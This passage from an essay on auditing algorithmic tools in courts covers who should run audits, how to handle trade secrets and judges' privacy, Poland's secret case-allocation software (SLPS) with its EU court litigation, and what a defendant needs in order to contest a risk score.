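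It makes sense for the vendor to test each version before release, the court to keep the log, and an outside body to check both. Defence lawyers and victims' organisations should help decide what counts as a faulty output and should see the results. People with no official role can also audit a tool if the records are open, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. Suttle and Lillis have published their code, data and prompts, so anyone can repeat their test on a newer model.

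### Trade secrets, independence and privacy

Vendors object that an audit would expose their trade secrets. Most of the checks described here need only the tool's inputs and outputs, which the court should log anyway. If an auditor needs the formula or code, they can inspect it under a confidentiality agreement and publish the findings without the code. This is a compromise, because the defendant has to trust the auditor instead of checking the tool himself. The court should demand access before it signs the contract, when it has the most bargaining power. If the vendor refuses, the court can choose a tool with a published formula, such as the PSA.

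Judges have a stronger objection, which is that a log of their prior views, decisions and reasons shows in detail how each of them works, and a government could use it to punish lenient judges. The court should replace judges' names with codes, let only the judiciary hold the key, and publish results only for the court as a whole. Judges can see their own figures, but nobody who controls promotions should see them. These measures won't hide individual judges' decisions in a court with only two judges, so small courts should pool their results. A judge's prior view needs the most protection because it is part of the judge's private deliberation. The court need only record it as one word, stored apart from the case file and deleted after the audit.

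Pooled figures will hide it if one judge is responsible for most of the harsh overrides. But an appeal or an ordinary disciplinary complaint is a better way to deal with that judge than a statistical ranking, which would mislabel many others by chance.

Case files also contain private facts about people who never agreed to take part in an audit. Auditors can work on the court's own computers, using files with the names removed, and take away only totals. They should use closed cases for swap tests and never send the files to a vendor's public chatbot. Keeping the files completely secret would protect privacy better, but then no one could find out whether the tool harms the people in them.

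### Poland's secret source code

Poland's random case-allocation system, SLPS, shows how much an audit depends on what outsiders may inspect. The Ministry of Justice developed it, and ordinary courts have used it since January 2018. Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021) mentions media reports that the system had picked the same judge several times in politically sensitive trials of the same person.

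If one person's three cases all go to the same judge, the cause could be manipulation or luck. With ten equally likely judges, the chance of this is 1 in 100, so among 500 people with three cases each, it will happen to about five by luck alone. To tell the difference, an auditor needs records of all case assignments, not just the suspicious ones.

The foundation litigated for four years before the ministry disclosed the algorithm, meaning a description of the rules the system follows. The source code remained secret. The Supreme Administrative Court had accepted that the algorithm could be public information, though DELab UW's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information* notes that the judgment left the limits of that right unclear. Another ruling, in the court's database, also treats the reports of each draw and the values assigned to each judge as public information.

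With the rules, the inputs and the reports, an auditor can check whether the draws look fair overall. But a program that chose at random 9,990 times and picked a favoured judge in ten important cases would pass almost any statistical test. To detect this, an auditor would need the source code and proof that the courts were running it. If the system also recorded the number from which it generated each random choice, the auditor could rerun any draw and see whether it picked the same judge.

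A Warsaw court referred the problem to the Court of Justice of the European Union in February 2025, in case C-159/25. According to EUR-Lex's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie* (2025), a court body had released a judge from her cases, allegedly in breach of national law, and SLPS had drawn a replacement. The Warsaw court asked whether a court with the replacement judge was still an independent tribunal established by law when nobody could see the system's source code or verify how it worked. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* argues that this secrecy makes it impossible to rebut the presumption that a draw was fair.

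The court's adviser, Advocate General Spielmann, gave a non-binding opinion on 19 March 2026. In his view, EU law allows random allocation by software if there are safeguards against arbitrary use and interference. He found more fault with the human step before the draw, and said that a court body may not take cases from a judge without set criteria and stated reasons, even if the draw that follows is perfectly random.

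On 15 October 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), the court ruled that a panel drawn by the system after a judge was released at her own request counts as an independent and impartial tribunal, even if that judge had no way to challenge the reassignment. It also said that the system should operate on transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference. Rules can be transparent without the source code being open, so the ruling does not necessarily give litigants a right to inspect the program.

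The ministry told the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, that it was preparing to commission an independent outside audit of the system's security. It has also reduced the system's role. In cases with three judges, the software now has to draw only the one who prepares the case, and the court's president may name the other two by open rules, such as alphabetical order. A ministry presentation on gov.pl reports practically no complaints a year later, but this is weak evidence because people rarely complain about interference they cannot see.

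EU Law Radar points out that SLPS may not legally count as AI. A court should therefore apply its audit rules to any software that can affect a case, whatever the vendor calls it.

### What a litigant needs to contest a tool

An audit protects defendants in general, but a particular defendant may still be treated unfairly because of a tool that passed. To contest this, he first needs to know that the judge used the tool. He should receive notice before the hearing that names the tool and its purpose. If notice comes after the decision, he can only appeal, and if he is in jail, he may lose his home before the appeal is heard.

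The defendant also needs to see the tool's output and what went into it. The man arrested for burglary can't explain that he missed a hearing because he was in hospital unless he knows that the missed hearing raised his score. If the judge read an AI summary, the defendant's lawyer needs the summary and a list of the documents behind it.

For more complex tools, software can estimate how much each input raised or lowered one person's result. Fahimi and colleagues see such explanations as a starting point for legal claims. They describe an Austrian algorithm that predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work and gave women lower scores for being female. A woman who was shown this could challenge it. But they add that explanations help only if the technique works and people receive the explanations and have the resources to act on them. A defendant without a lawyer may get little from a list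 of weights. The law is also unsettled on how much a court must explain. According to EU Law Radar, a court in Sofia has asked the EU's judges how much of an algorithm a court expert must explain after using software to write a report.

A defendant needs the local error rates for people with his score. He can use "Of 100 people here with this score, 70 had no new arrest" in an argument, but not "This tool has an AUC of 0.70." If the audit found that the tool overstates the risk for people like him, the court should tell him that too.

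Finally, the defendant needs a right of appeal with a test he can meet. Spielmann thought that judges need no separate remedy over the allocation of cases as long as the parties can have its lawfulness reviewed in the case itself. The same approach would suit other tools. But if a defendant must prove that the score changed the result, he will nearly always lose, as Eric Loomis did when the judge said the sentence would have been the same without it. It would be fairer if he only had to show that the output contained a material error. A different judge, who has not seen the score, could then decide his release again within a few days.
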